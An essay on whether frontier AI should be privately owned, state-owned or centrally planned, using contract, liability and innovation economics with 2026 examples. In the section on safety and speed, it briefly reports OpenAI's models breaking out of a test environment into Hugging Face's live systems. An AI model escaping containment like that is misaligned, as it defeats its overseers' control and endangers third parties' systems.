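# Private competition, state ownership or central planning for frontier AI

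## What are the options, and who owns frontier AI today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work takes skilled researchers, large amounts of data and, above all, compute, which means the chips, data centres and processing time a developer needs to train a model and run it for users. In late 2026, a small number of firms in the United States and China build these models. They compete for customers, staff and chips, and most of them belong to private investors.

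People now disagree politically about whether that arrangement is good. Some want the state to own the developers, or at least to take a share of their profits. Others want one government-led project in place of several rival companies, or a planner who assigns chips and research tasks. Much of this is called "state control", which is confusing because the term covers four different things.

### Four questions inside "state control"

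Who owns the developer? Who decides what it may train and release? Who allocates its compute? And who receives the profit?

In a small family business one person may hold all four, but at a frontier developer they are divided among different parties. Shareholders own Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, but the US government has intervened in decisions about their release. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered the company to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

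Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and Google also builds competing models.

Working out who gains from OpenAI today also means looking at its suppliers as well as its owners. Microsoft is both, since it owns part of OpenAI and supplies it with computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. OpenAI's own revenue for its third quarter was about the same, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Microsoft's $10 billion is revenue rather than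 profit, and it has data centres to pay for.

Keeping the four questions apart also helps in assessing claims that sound more dramatic than they are. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, counting equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes as early forms of it. Kalash is right that governments are more involved than they were, but a subsidy need not change who owns or runs a company. His test is so broad that it would count most European farms as partly nationalised because they receive subsidies. The other measures also differ in what they give a government. A non-voting share provides a financial stake but no say in decisions, and a veto lets the government block a decision even if it has no money in the company.

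### The eight structures

Under private competition, several privately owned firms build and sell rival models, and each buys whatever compute it can pay for. A regulated utility is also privately owned, but a regulator sets or approves its prices, service obligations or investments, as with many water and electricity companies.

Under a minority state shareholding, the government owns a small part of a company. Whether its shares carry votes can matter more than how many it holds. Kalash, for instance, would suspend or cap the votes and place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds investments for the public), so that the ministry regulating a company is not also its shareholder.

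Nationalisation transfers a private company or its assets to state ownership. Under soft nationalisation, the company stays privately owned, but the state gains more control over its decisions through licences, contracts, export rules or the threat of them. This control is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed point at which ordinary regulation becomes soft nationalisation.

A public option is a publicly owned service that competes with private ones, much as a public broadcaster competes with commercial channels. In a single project, only one organisation in a country or alliance may train the most capable models. A government, a consortium of companies or several states together might own it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models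 of their own. This is closer to a public option shared by several countries than to a single project, because American and Chinese firms would carry on as before.

Planned allocation means that an authority assigns compute, money or research tasks instead of leaving this to market prices. It can be combined with private or state ownership, since a planner can ration chips among private firms as well as state laboratories.

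| Structure | Who owns the developer | Who decides on training and release | Who allocates compute | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private competition | Private shareholders of several rival firms | Each firm, within the general law | The market | Shareholders |
| Regulated utility | Private shareholders | The firm, within its regulator's conditions | The firm, sometimes with the regulator's approval for large investments | Shareholders, often up to a limit the regulator allows |
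| Minority state shareholding | Private shareholders, with a small part in state hands | The firm; the state has a say only if its shares carry votes or special rights | The market | Shareholders, including the public in proportion to its stake |
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | The firm on paper, the state more and more in practice | The market, under growing state direction | Mostly private shareholders |
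| Full nationalisation | The state | The state, or managers it appoints | The state, through its budget | The state |
| Public option | The state owns one developer, private shareholders the others | Each developer for its own models | A public budget for the public developer, the market for the others | The public from its own service, shareholders from theirs |
| Single project | A government, a consortium or several states | The project's governing body | The project, for all frontier training | Whoever its charter names |
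| Planned allocation | Private shareholders or the state | The owner, within what the planner supplies | The planner | The owner, unless the plan provides otherwise |

Governments can combine these approaches. A state could hold shares in a regulated utility, or run a public option while a planner rations chips.

### Who owns the developers

The leading American developers all have private owners, but the form of ownership varies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Elon Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations.

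Despite its name, a public benefit corporation is a private company. Its board must balance shareholders' interests against a stated social mission, but the legal form gives the state no ownership stake. "Going public", which means listing on a stock exchange, also doesn't bring a company any closer to state ownership.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened trading at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are responsible for protecting the company's mission, counterbalances them. The trust has one special share that carries votes but no right to profit, which deliberately separates control from money.

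It is less clear how much control the trust has. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directly, but that the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust can also be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes agree. If the founders' shares count towards that majority, the founders could dissolve it alone. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees might "ally against the trustee". Nobody has yet tested these arrangements in a real dispute.

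OpenAI remains unlisted, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation that does the commercial work, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that objected to the restructuring, read the corporate filings and found that the Foundation has real powers. It appoints the company's directors and can halt the release of a model, and the directors must put the mission ahead of the shareholders on safety and security decisions. That reading deserves some weight because it comes from critics. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* traces the safety commitments to agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so two state governments shaped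 the company's governing rules without buying shares in it.

The Foundation is also a large part-owner. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, though the restructuring came only in late October. Microsoft's holding fell from about 27% after the restructuring to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

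State-linked foreign investors have bought minority stakes in frontier AI companies without gaining control of them. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round, and that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, put $3 billion into xAI, a stake due to become SpaceX shares.

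### Who owns the compute

In 2019 governments owned the largest AI supercomputers, led by the US Department of Energy's Summit and Sierra, which were built for many kinds of science. Companies have since become the main owners. In the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), their share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

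The performance of the leading public systems still grew 1.9-fold each year, but that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to roughly eightfold. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But governments disclose their systems more readily than companies do, so the true shift towards private ownership was probably larger.

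More recent figures count chips rather than supercomputers and do not divide owners into public and private, but they do give a minimum for the private share. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

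Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI owns hardly any of the chips it uses, so a government that nationalised it would mainly acquire its staff, models and contracts.

### Four regions

In the United States, private companies own frontier AI, but the government intervenes in particular decisions. One example is the export order of June 2026. Another began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks collapsed in February 2026, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. The courts have since split. *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, in Financial Express, describes an August ruling largely in Anthropic's favour and a September appeal decision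 that upheld a separate designation. Washington has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Anyone arguing that soft nationalisation is under way in the West would cite these events, but an export order and a purchasing dispute still leave a company in control of most of its decisions.

In China, private and listed companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build the leading models, while the state steers the sector as an industrial project. Estimates of China's share of compute depend on whether they count machines by location or by owner. Pilz and colleagues estimate that about 15% of AI supercomputer performance was located in China in March 2025, against 75% in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of compute at the end of that year, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States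 "controls" 75% of compute, but their figure measures where machines are located, and a machine in Texas may serve a customer in Singapore.

Europe relies most openly on public money and has achieved the least at the frontier. It hosts about 5% of compute. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips, for a total of more than half a million. Google has the equivalent of 5 million H100s. The comparison is rough because newer chips do the work of several H100s, but the full plan would have to succeed for Europe to approach the computing capacity of one American company.

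The Gulf states have gone furthest in using the state as an investor. They invest sovereign wealth in data centres at home and developers abroad, which gives them a claim on future profits but, so far, little say over what those developers train.

### Why safety and speed need separate verdicts

Under a given ownership structure, AI development can be fast or slow, and careful or careless. People who argue about ownership often shift from discussing speed to discussing care, or the reverse, partly because they disagree about whether speed is good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that failing to build the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Someone who cares mainly about the benefits will count a slow structure as a failure, while someone who wants more time for testing may count it as a success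 on the same evidence.

Speed and safety need separate evidence, because neither can be inferred from the other. For speed, NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. For safety, one example is the breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the breach to safeguards that OpenAI had reduced and a test environment that it had failed to isolate. They add that any organisation can practise containment, whether or not it owns a frontier model.

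Developers sometimes give up speed for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, observed that the company did this when it felt it was ahead, so we don't know what it would do if it were behind. Delay also does not always improve safety. The June export order kept powerful models out of circulation, but it cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, some of whom might have used the models to find and fix their own security weaknesses. Likewise, the slow growth of public supercomputers since 2019 is good evidence that governments have built less and more slowly than companies, but it doesn't show whether a government laboratory would have been more careful with what it built.

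## Why would ownership affect how safely AI is developed?

Economists have a theory of when a government body would be more careful than a company, although they developed it for prisons. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a state should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to run it. They begin by noting that ownership wouldn't matter if a contract could cover everything. A government that could write down exactly what it wanted, and check that it got it, would receive the same service from a contractor as from its own employees.

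Non-contractible quality is the part of a service, often its safety, that can't be fully specified and enforced in a contract or rule. A prison contract can fix the number of meals, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. In situations the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the prison decides what to do. Economists call this power the residual right of control, and the model is based on the difference in who holds it under public and private ownership.

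### The model

A manager runs a facility and can put effort into two kinds of change: cost cuts, which save money but lower quality, and improvements, which raise quality by more than they cost. The contract neither forbids nor rewards these changes.

Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, c(e) the money this saves and b(e) the harm it does to quality. Let i be the effort spent on improvements and β(i) their value after costs. Society does best when the manager chooses e and i to maximise

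c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private manager owns the facility, so he can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving, and the public bears the resulting harm. To profit from an improvement, however, he has to persuade the government to pay extra for it. Under the model's assumptions, the two sides split the gain from such a deal equally, so he gets half.

A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, and the government counts the harm as well as the saving. The manager also has less bargaining power, because the government can hire someone else and still use part of the idea. In the model, λ (lambda) is the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular manager. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the manager receives λ/2 of the net gain.

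Each manager adds effort until one more unit of it brings in exactly one unit of reward. This gives the following first-order conditions, where a prime marks the extra gain from a little more effort:

| | Effort on cost cuts | Effort on improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

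The harm term, b′(e), is missing from the private row, so a private owner cuts costs too much. He also improves too little, because he gets only half the benefit. The public manager takes the harm into account, but his share of any gain is so small that he does too little cost-cutting and too little improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a cost cut saves 10, harms safety by 15 and takes effort worth 1. An improvement is worth 20 and takes effort worth 8. Let λ be one half, so the public manager can claim a quarter of any gain and a private owner can claim half.

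The private owner makes the cut, because it brings him 10 for an effort of 1. He also makes the improvement, because he gets 10, half of the 20 it is worth, for an effort of 8. The public manager would get only 5 from the improvement, which isn't worth an effort of 8. He doesn't make the cut either, because it would lose 5 overall and leave no gain for him to share.

In this example, society would do best with the improvement alone, which is worth 12. Private ownership yields only 6 because the owner also makes a cut that does more harm than good, but that is still better than public ownership, which yields nothing.

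That ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the cut did harm of more than 21, private ownership would be worse than doing nothing. And if the public manager were irreplaceable (λ = 1), he would get 10 for making the improvement, so he would make it but not the cut, which is the ideal result. Top AI researchers are hard to replace, so a state laboratory might give them stronger incentives than a typical government office gives its staff, if it could pay them accordingly.

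Unlike this example, the original model by Hart and colleagues assumes that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings, though they accept that it can, for instance when a contractor fails to train its guards. In their model, the government and the owner also bargain efficiently afterwards. In this example, the government would pay the owner 12.5 not to make the cut, which is the 10 he would have saved plus half of the net loss of 5 that the deal prevents. Society would lose only the wasted effort and end up with 11. But a government can't make this deal over a cut it doesn't know about, and outsiders may never learn that an AI developer tested a model less thoroughly than it could have.

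### What counts as a cost cut at an AI developer?

A developer can save money and time by shortening its pre-release tests, spending less on protecting its models from theft, or moving compute from alignment research (work on making models reliably do what people intend) to products. Safety improvements would include a better test for deception and a more secure place to run experiments.

A rule can require tests, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly the testers should look for problems. Prison standards have the same weakness. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory, and they typically required a written policy without specifying its contents. ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service, found that its contract let it hire guards who had previously guarded warehouse goods. Detainees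 rioted there in June 1995, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

The model fits AI less well when it comes to who pays for improvements. In the prison case, the government buys the service and can pay for a better one. An AI developer's customers will pay for a model that writes better code, but they have little reason to pay for a lower risk to strangers. That risk is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's users, where the market already encourages care, from accidents that hurt others. Trout adds that developers do too little safety research because the upfront cost is high and rivals share the benefits.

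If nobody will pay for the improvement, the private owner in the example makes only the cut, and society ends up with −6, compared with zero under public ownership. The usual argument for private ownership is that it encourages innovation, but this applies to safety innovation only if someone will buy it. Governments could become that buyer without owning a developer, by paying for safety research or offering prizes for it.

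Competition helps with the qualities that customers can judge. Hart and colleagues find that private firms produce the ideal outcome in the extreme case where customers assess quality perfectly and many firms compete at every quality level. Their model doesn't include a race between developers, which can push them to spend less time on safety.

### When does each form win?

Hart and colleagues describe two situations in which private ownership is clearly better. In the first, cutting costs does little harm to quality, as with refuse collection. In the second, there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives, so the private firm's stronger incentive to improve is the deciding factor.

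Public ownership is better when the harm from cost cuts nearly cancels the savings, and either improvements are unimportant or public managers have almost as strong an incentive to make them as private owners do.

According to the paper, prisons roughly meet these conditions. It makes a cautious case against privatising them, especially high-security ones, but the evidence is thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators played down the difference because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one.

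Frontier AI falls between the clear cases because cost cuts could do great harm and improvements matter a great deal. It most resembles health care, where Hart and colleagues see the same potential for harm and benefit, as well as customers who can't easily judge what they are getting. They decline to judge health care because they think it needs a more detailed model.

In defence, they favour private firms for designing weapons, because innovation is important and a government can specify how a weapon must perform. But they favour public control of the armed forces, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could hold the country to ransom. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private contractor to clearly breach its contract, by which time it could be too late.

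Today's AI developers look more like weapons designers than armed forces, although nobody can yet specify a safety requirement as precisely as a missile's range. If their systems became powerful enough to threaten a government, the armed forces would be the better comparison. That would be a reason for the state to control how the systems are used, which it can do without owning the company that designs them.

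Andrei Shleifer, one of the three economists, argued more firmly for private ownership in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998). He wrote that state ownership is likely to be better only where cost-cutting can seriously damage aspects of quality that a contract can't enforce, innovation is relatively unimportant, competition is weak and reputation does little to discipline firms. Cost-cutting could plausibly do such damage in frontier AI, but innovation is important there. Reputation does little to prevent rare disasters, because a careless company can go years without one.

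Shleifer also discussed nonprofit providers, whose managers gain less from cutting quality because they can't pocket the profit. This is relevant to the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the worked example, the owner makes the harmful cut because he controls the facility and keeps the 10. A foundation or trust that can stop a release and has little to gain from it would decide differently. Anthropic's trust fits this description better than the OpenAI Foundation because the trust has no right to profit, while the foundation holds a very large stake in the company it oversees. But managers and staff at both companies own shares, and they make most of the daily decisions about testing.

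### Harm larger than the company

The law can make a private owner care about harm by letting victims sue. If the owner in the example had to pay for the full 15, he would decide against the cut. This works only as long as the company can pay.

Ownership could affect safety because an owner can lose no more than its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so he treats a $100,000 accident as if it were a $30,000 one. By the same logic, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

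In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. If a risk-neutral company must pay for any accident it causes but has assets y smaller than L, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. The larger the gap between y and L, the less care it takes.

Suppose an AI developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident costing $2 trillion, of which it could pay at most $100 billion. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the chance. This would save society $1 billion a year on average but reduce the company's expected bill by only $50 million, so a company guided by profit alone wouldn't take the precaution.

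Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined whether AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion. He concluded that the large technology companies could afford it and that most start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might raise the money if their investors stayed calm. Those two have since reached valuations above $1 trillion, so $20 billion now looks manageable for them. But Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and a catastrophe could cost far more. A company's market value might also collapse just when victims needed the money.

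Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers would jointly own and that would inspect them.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to be careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and to weaken those incentives when insurers can't. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its behaviour has no financial reason to be careful. Insurance therefore has the same problem as contracts, because the insurer can't base the premium on testing it can't assess.

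Lawmakers could also make a developer's wealthy backers liable. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if those backers have assets at stake and can control what the company does. Microsoft, which owns 24% of OpenAI, clearly has the assets, but it is less clear that it has enough control.

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from certain lawsuits over users' misuse of their models if they join a system of private oversight. This would give companies a strong reason to join, but it would also remove one of their financial reasons to be careful. It would improve safety only if the private overseers were stricter than the courts would have been.

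State ownership would make victims more likely to receive compensation, because a government can raise taxes to pay them. But this greater ability to pay does little by itself to make the laboratory careful, because the official who shortens a test doesn't pay the damages.

### A government with its own aims

Everything so far assumes that the government wants what is best for the rest of society. Hart and colleagues also consider two cases where it does not. In the first, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than a prospective manager will pay for an insecure public job. In the second, politicians who want the votes of public employees privatise too little.

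For AI, a government in a hurry may be the greater danger. Suppose the officials in charge of a state laboratory want a military advantage and count only a third of the harm from the cost cut, 5 instead of 15. The cut now appears to be worth 5. The public manager's quarter share, 1.25, is more than his effort of 1, so he makes the cut but still doesn't make the improvement. Society ends up with −6, compared with 6 under private ownership in the original example.

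The public manager was careful only because his employer was. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that governments would always be more cautious than companies, since it began when the company refused to allow two uses of its models that it considered dangerous. But that dispute was about how the military would use models, so it is weaker evidence of how carefully the Pentagon would test them.

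### What if regulators could specify more of safety?

Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, so better rules reduce the part of quality that contracts can't specify. If a regulator could identify and forbid the harmful cut in the example, the private owner would make only the improvement, as long as someone paid for it. Society would get the full 12, while the public manager would still produce nothing. Progress in measuring AI safety therefore strengthens the case for regulated private companies over state ownership.

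A regulator can check whether outside testers had access to a model for a month, whether the company stored the model on secure machines and whether it reported an accident on time. It is harder to judge whether the company's own researchers looked seriously for faults they would rather not find.

A government might also weaken a developer's motive to cut costs by paying most of them, because the owner would then keep little of any saving. But *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* examines such cost-sharing and finds that managers spend more on perks when someone else is paying. In that model, public ownership is still preferable if the temptation to cut quality is important enough.

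Better rules also need someone to enforce them. ESMOR broke explicit contract terms on training guards, and the immigration service didn't do all it could to make the company comply, even though it had officials in the building. ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with those officials. An AI regulator, or a ministry that owned the laboratory, would need a legal right to see test results and staff who could understand them.

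## What is the case for competing private companies?

The case for private competition is mainly about speed. Its supporters say rival companies try more ideas, raise more money, pay enough to attract scarce researchers, and work hard because customers can leave.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2026 column that nationalising American AI would hand the lead to competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He accepted that top-down control worked for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state plays a much larger part in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

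The US lead over China supports the case for private companies less than it seems to. Epoch AI finds that US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. But private companies lead in both countries, so the gap doesn't show whether private ownership is faster. A fair test would need a state laboratory with a similar budget, and no government has publicly set one up.

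Cowen also treats the contest as an arms race. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) rejects this framing and treats AI as a broad source of economic growth, which one country can enjoy without another losing it. On that view, a few months' delay would do much less harm than Cowen supposes.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) thinks it naive to suppose that a government could hire experts by "cutting a bigger check". This helps Cowen's case, because even a generously funded state laboratory might struggle to keep its staff. When two companies bid for the same researcher, however, they raise the salary without increasing the number of researchers, at least for a few years.

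In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which nobody knows beforehand which firms or technical approaches will succeed. Friedrich Hayek made the closely related argument that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy. If the government part-owned AI developers, Thierer argues, officials would have to pick which ones to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials. The Cato Institute (2026) recalls old headlines about Yahoo winning the search wars and whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had invested in either as its national champion would have backed a company that later lost its lead.

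Some of Thierer's evidence concerns regulation more than ownership. In the 1970s Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices. He concluded that the board served the airlines it regulated, and he helped to abolish it. Thierer's example of the danger to free speech is that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Those airlines and broadcasters were private companies, so a government evidently doesn't need to own a company to put pressure on it. His example of US Steel is more relevant to ownership, because the Trump administration used a special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

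Private AI companies seek government support too. The AI Now Institute describes how the largest ones invoke the race with China to ask for it, and warns that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive.

### Does rivalry make companies innovate?

A company that dominates its market gains less from an invention than a new entrant would, because the new product replaces one it was already selling. Suppose a protected monopolist makes a profit of 60, and an invention would raise this to 100. The monopolist would gain 40, while an entrant who could take over the market with the same invention would gain 100. If the invention cost 70 to develop, only the entrant would develop it.

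Economists call this the replacement effect, from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The entrant gets the full 100 only if the invention is so good that the old method can't compete. But Arrow shows that the monopolist has less incentive than the entrant for smaller inventions too.

For example, suppose customers buy 20 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 10 to make. An invention cuts the cost to 8. A monopolist would raise output from 5 units to 6, and its profit would rise from 25 to 36, a gain of 11. In a competitive industry, the price is already 10 and customers buy 10 units, so an outside inventor could charge the producers a royalty of 2 per unit and collect 20.

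Arrow uses "monopoly" to mean a market that others can't enter. He considers a company that leads because of its last invention closer to competition if newcomers can still challenge it. Today's AI leaders are in that position, but a company that a government protected from all rivals would be a monopoly in his sense. Arrow's argument applies less clearly to a state laboratory, because an owner indifferent to profit wouldn't mind replacing its old product. A state laboratory's more likely weakness is the one in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, where public managers keep little of the value of their improvements.

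Arrow's result concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that the ranking can reverse. In its model, a monopolist selling both the old and new products has more reason to innovate than an entrant competing with the old product's maker, provided the new product is better. This is because the monopolist can set both prices, while the entrant has to compete for customers. A new frontier model is usually better than the old one, so this exception may well matter for AI.

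In the 1940s, Joseph Schumpeter gave economists a more general reason to doubt that competition helps. Companies innovate to earn profits, and competition shrinks those profits. If the entrant in the first example expected rivals to copy its invention and leave it with 20, it wouldn't spend 70 either.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that both effects are real, and that their relative importance depends on how close the companies are in technology. The example below illustrates this with invented profits, assuming a company that has fallen behind earns nothing.

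| | Profit when level with a rival | Profit when ahead | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Fierce competition | 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Fierce competition gives evenly matched companies more reason to innovate to get ahead of each other, but gives a company that is behind little reason to catch up. It also leaves more industries with a clear leader and a discouraged follower. So innovation should first rise and then fall as competition increases.

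Aghion and colleagues found this pattern among 311 companies listed in London, using data from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, gave more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5% of sales. Successful innovation can itself reduce competition, so they also used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that had other causes, and found a curve of the same shape. The study covers many industries, but it doesn't compare private with state ownership.

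### How close is the race?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

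The race is less open than that suggests. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models up to June 2026, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever led, and OpenAI led on all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026. Some of the changes may not be real, because the scores' uncertainty ranges often overlap.

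Still, the leader's rivals were rarely far behind. When Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, its model scored less than one point above OpenAI's best. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead equaled about three weeks of progress. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, the two companies were nearly level, and competition should have pushed them to innovate.

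The history of the index gives this some support. During the year GPT-4 led, none of OpenAI's updates beat the model's original score. Anthropic then took the lead, OpenAI regained it 40 days later, and Anthropic led again that summer. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and beat the record by more than six points. This fits the idea that rivals spur each other on. But OpenAI must have begun work on those models well before it lost the lead, and growth in compute could explain much of the progress.

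Customers gain when a given capability becomes cheaper. The index shows how soon smaller models, which usually cost less to run, catch up with larger ones, though it doesn't include prices. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini came within a point of that score, and in April 2026 Kimi K2.6 passed it. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means its developer, Moonshot, has published the trained model for anyone with suitable hardware to run. Several companies can therefore sell access to it and undercut each other.

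Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It puts the gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace, so the length of the lag depends on how it is measured.

On either measure, a developer has only a few months to charge for something that customers can't get elsewhere. Schumpeter worried about this problem. OpenAI's recent quarterly loss was about as large as its revenue, which puts its margin far outside the range at which patenting peaked in Britain. The comparison is loose, since a company can lose money by investing heavily as well as by charging too little. Investors have so far covered the losses because they expect large profits later. Few legislatures would fund losses on that scale for a product that might be out of date within months.

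The money could stop if those expectations changed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the government to take over the two companies in that case. Private capital is an advantage while investors are optimistic, but a less dependable one than Cowen's argument suggests.

### What if only a few companies can afford it?

Military aircraft developers faced rising costs too, as the economist Charles Hitch explained in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the US Army Air Corps flew them against each other. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost the money they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, developing an aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so the Air Force usually chose a company based on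 drawings and paid its development costs.

Hitch thought the new system was far from ideal. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and no competition remained after it chose. Frontier AI still works more like the old system, because several companies build complete models at their investors' risk and customers compare the results. If costs rose until only one company could afford to continue, most of the case for private ownership set out here would no longer hold.

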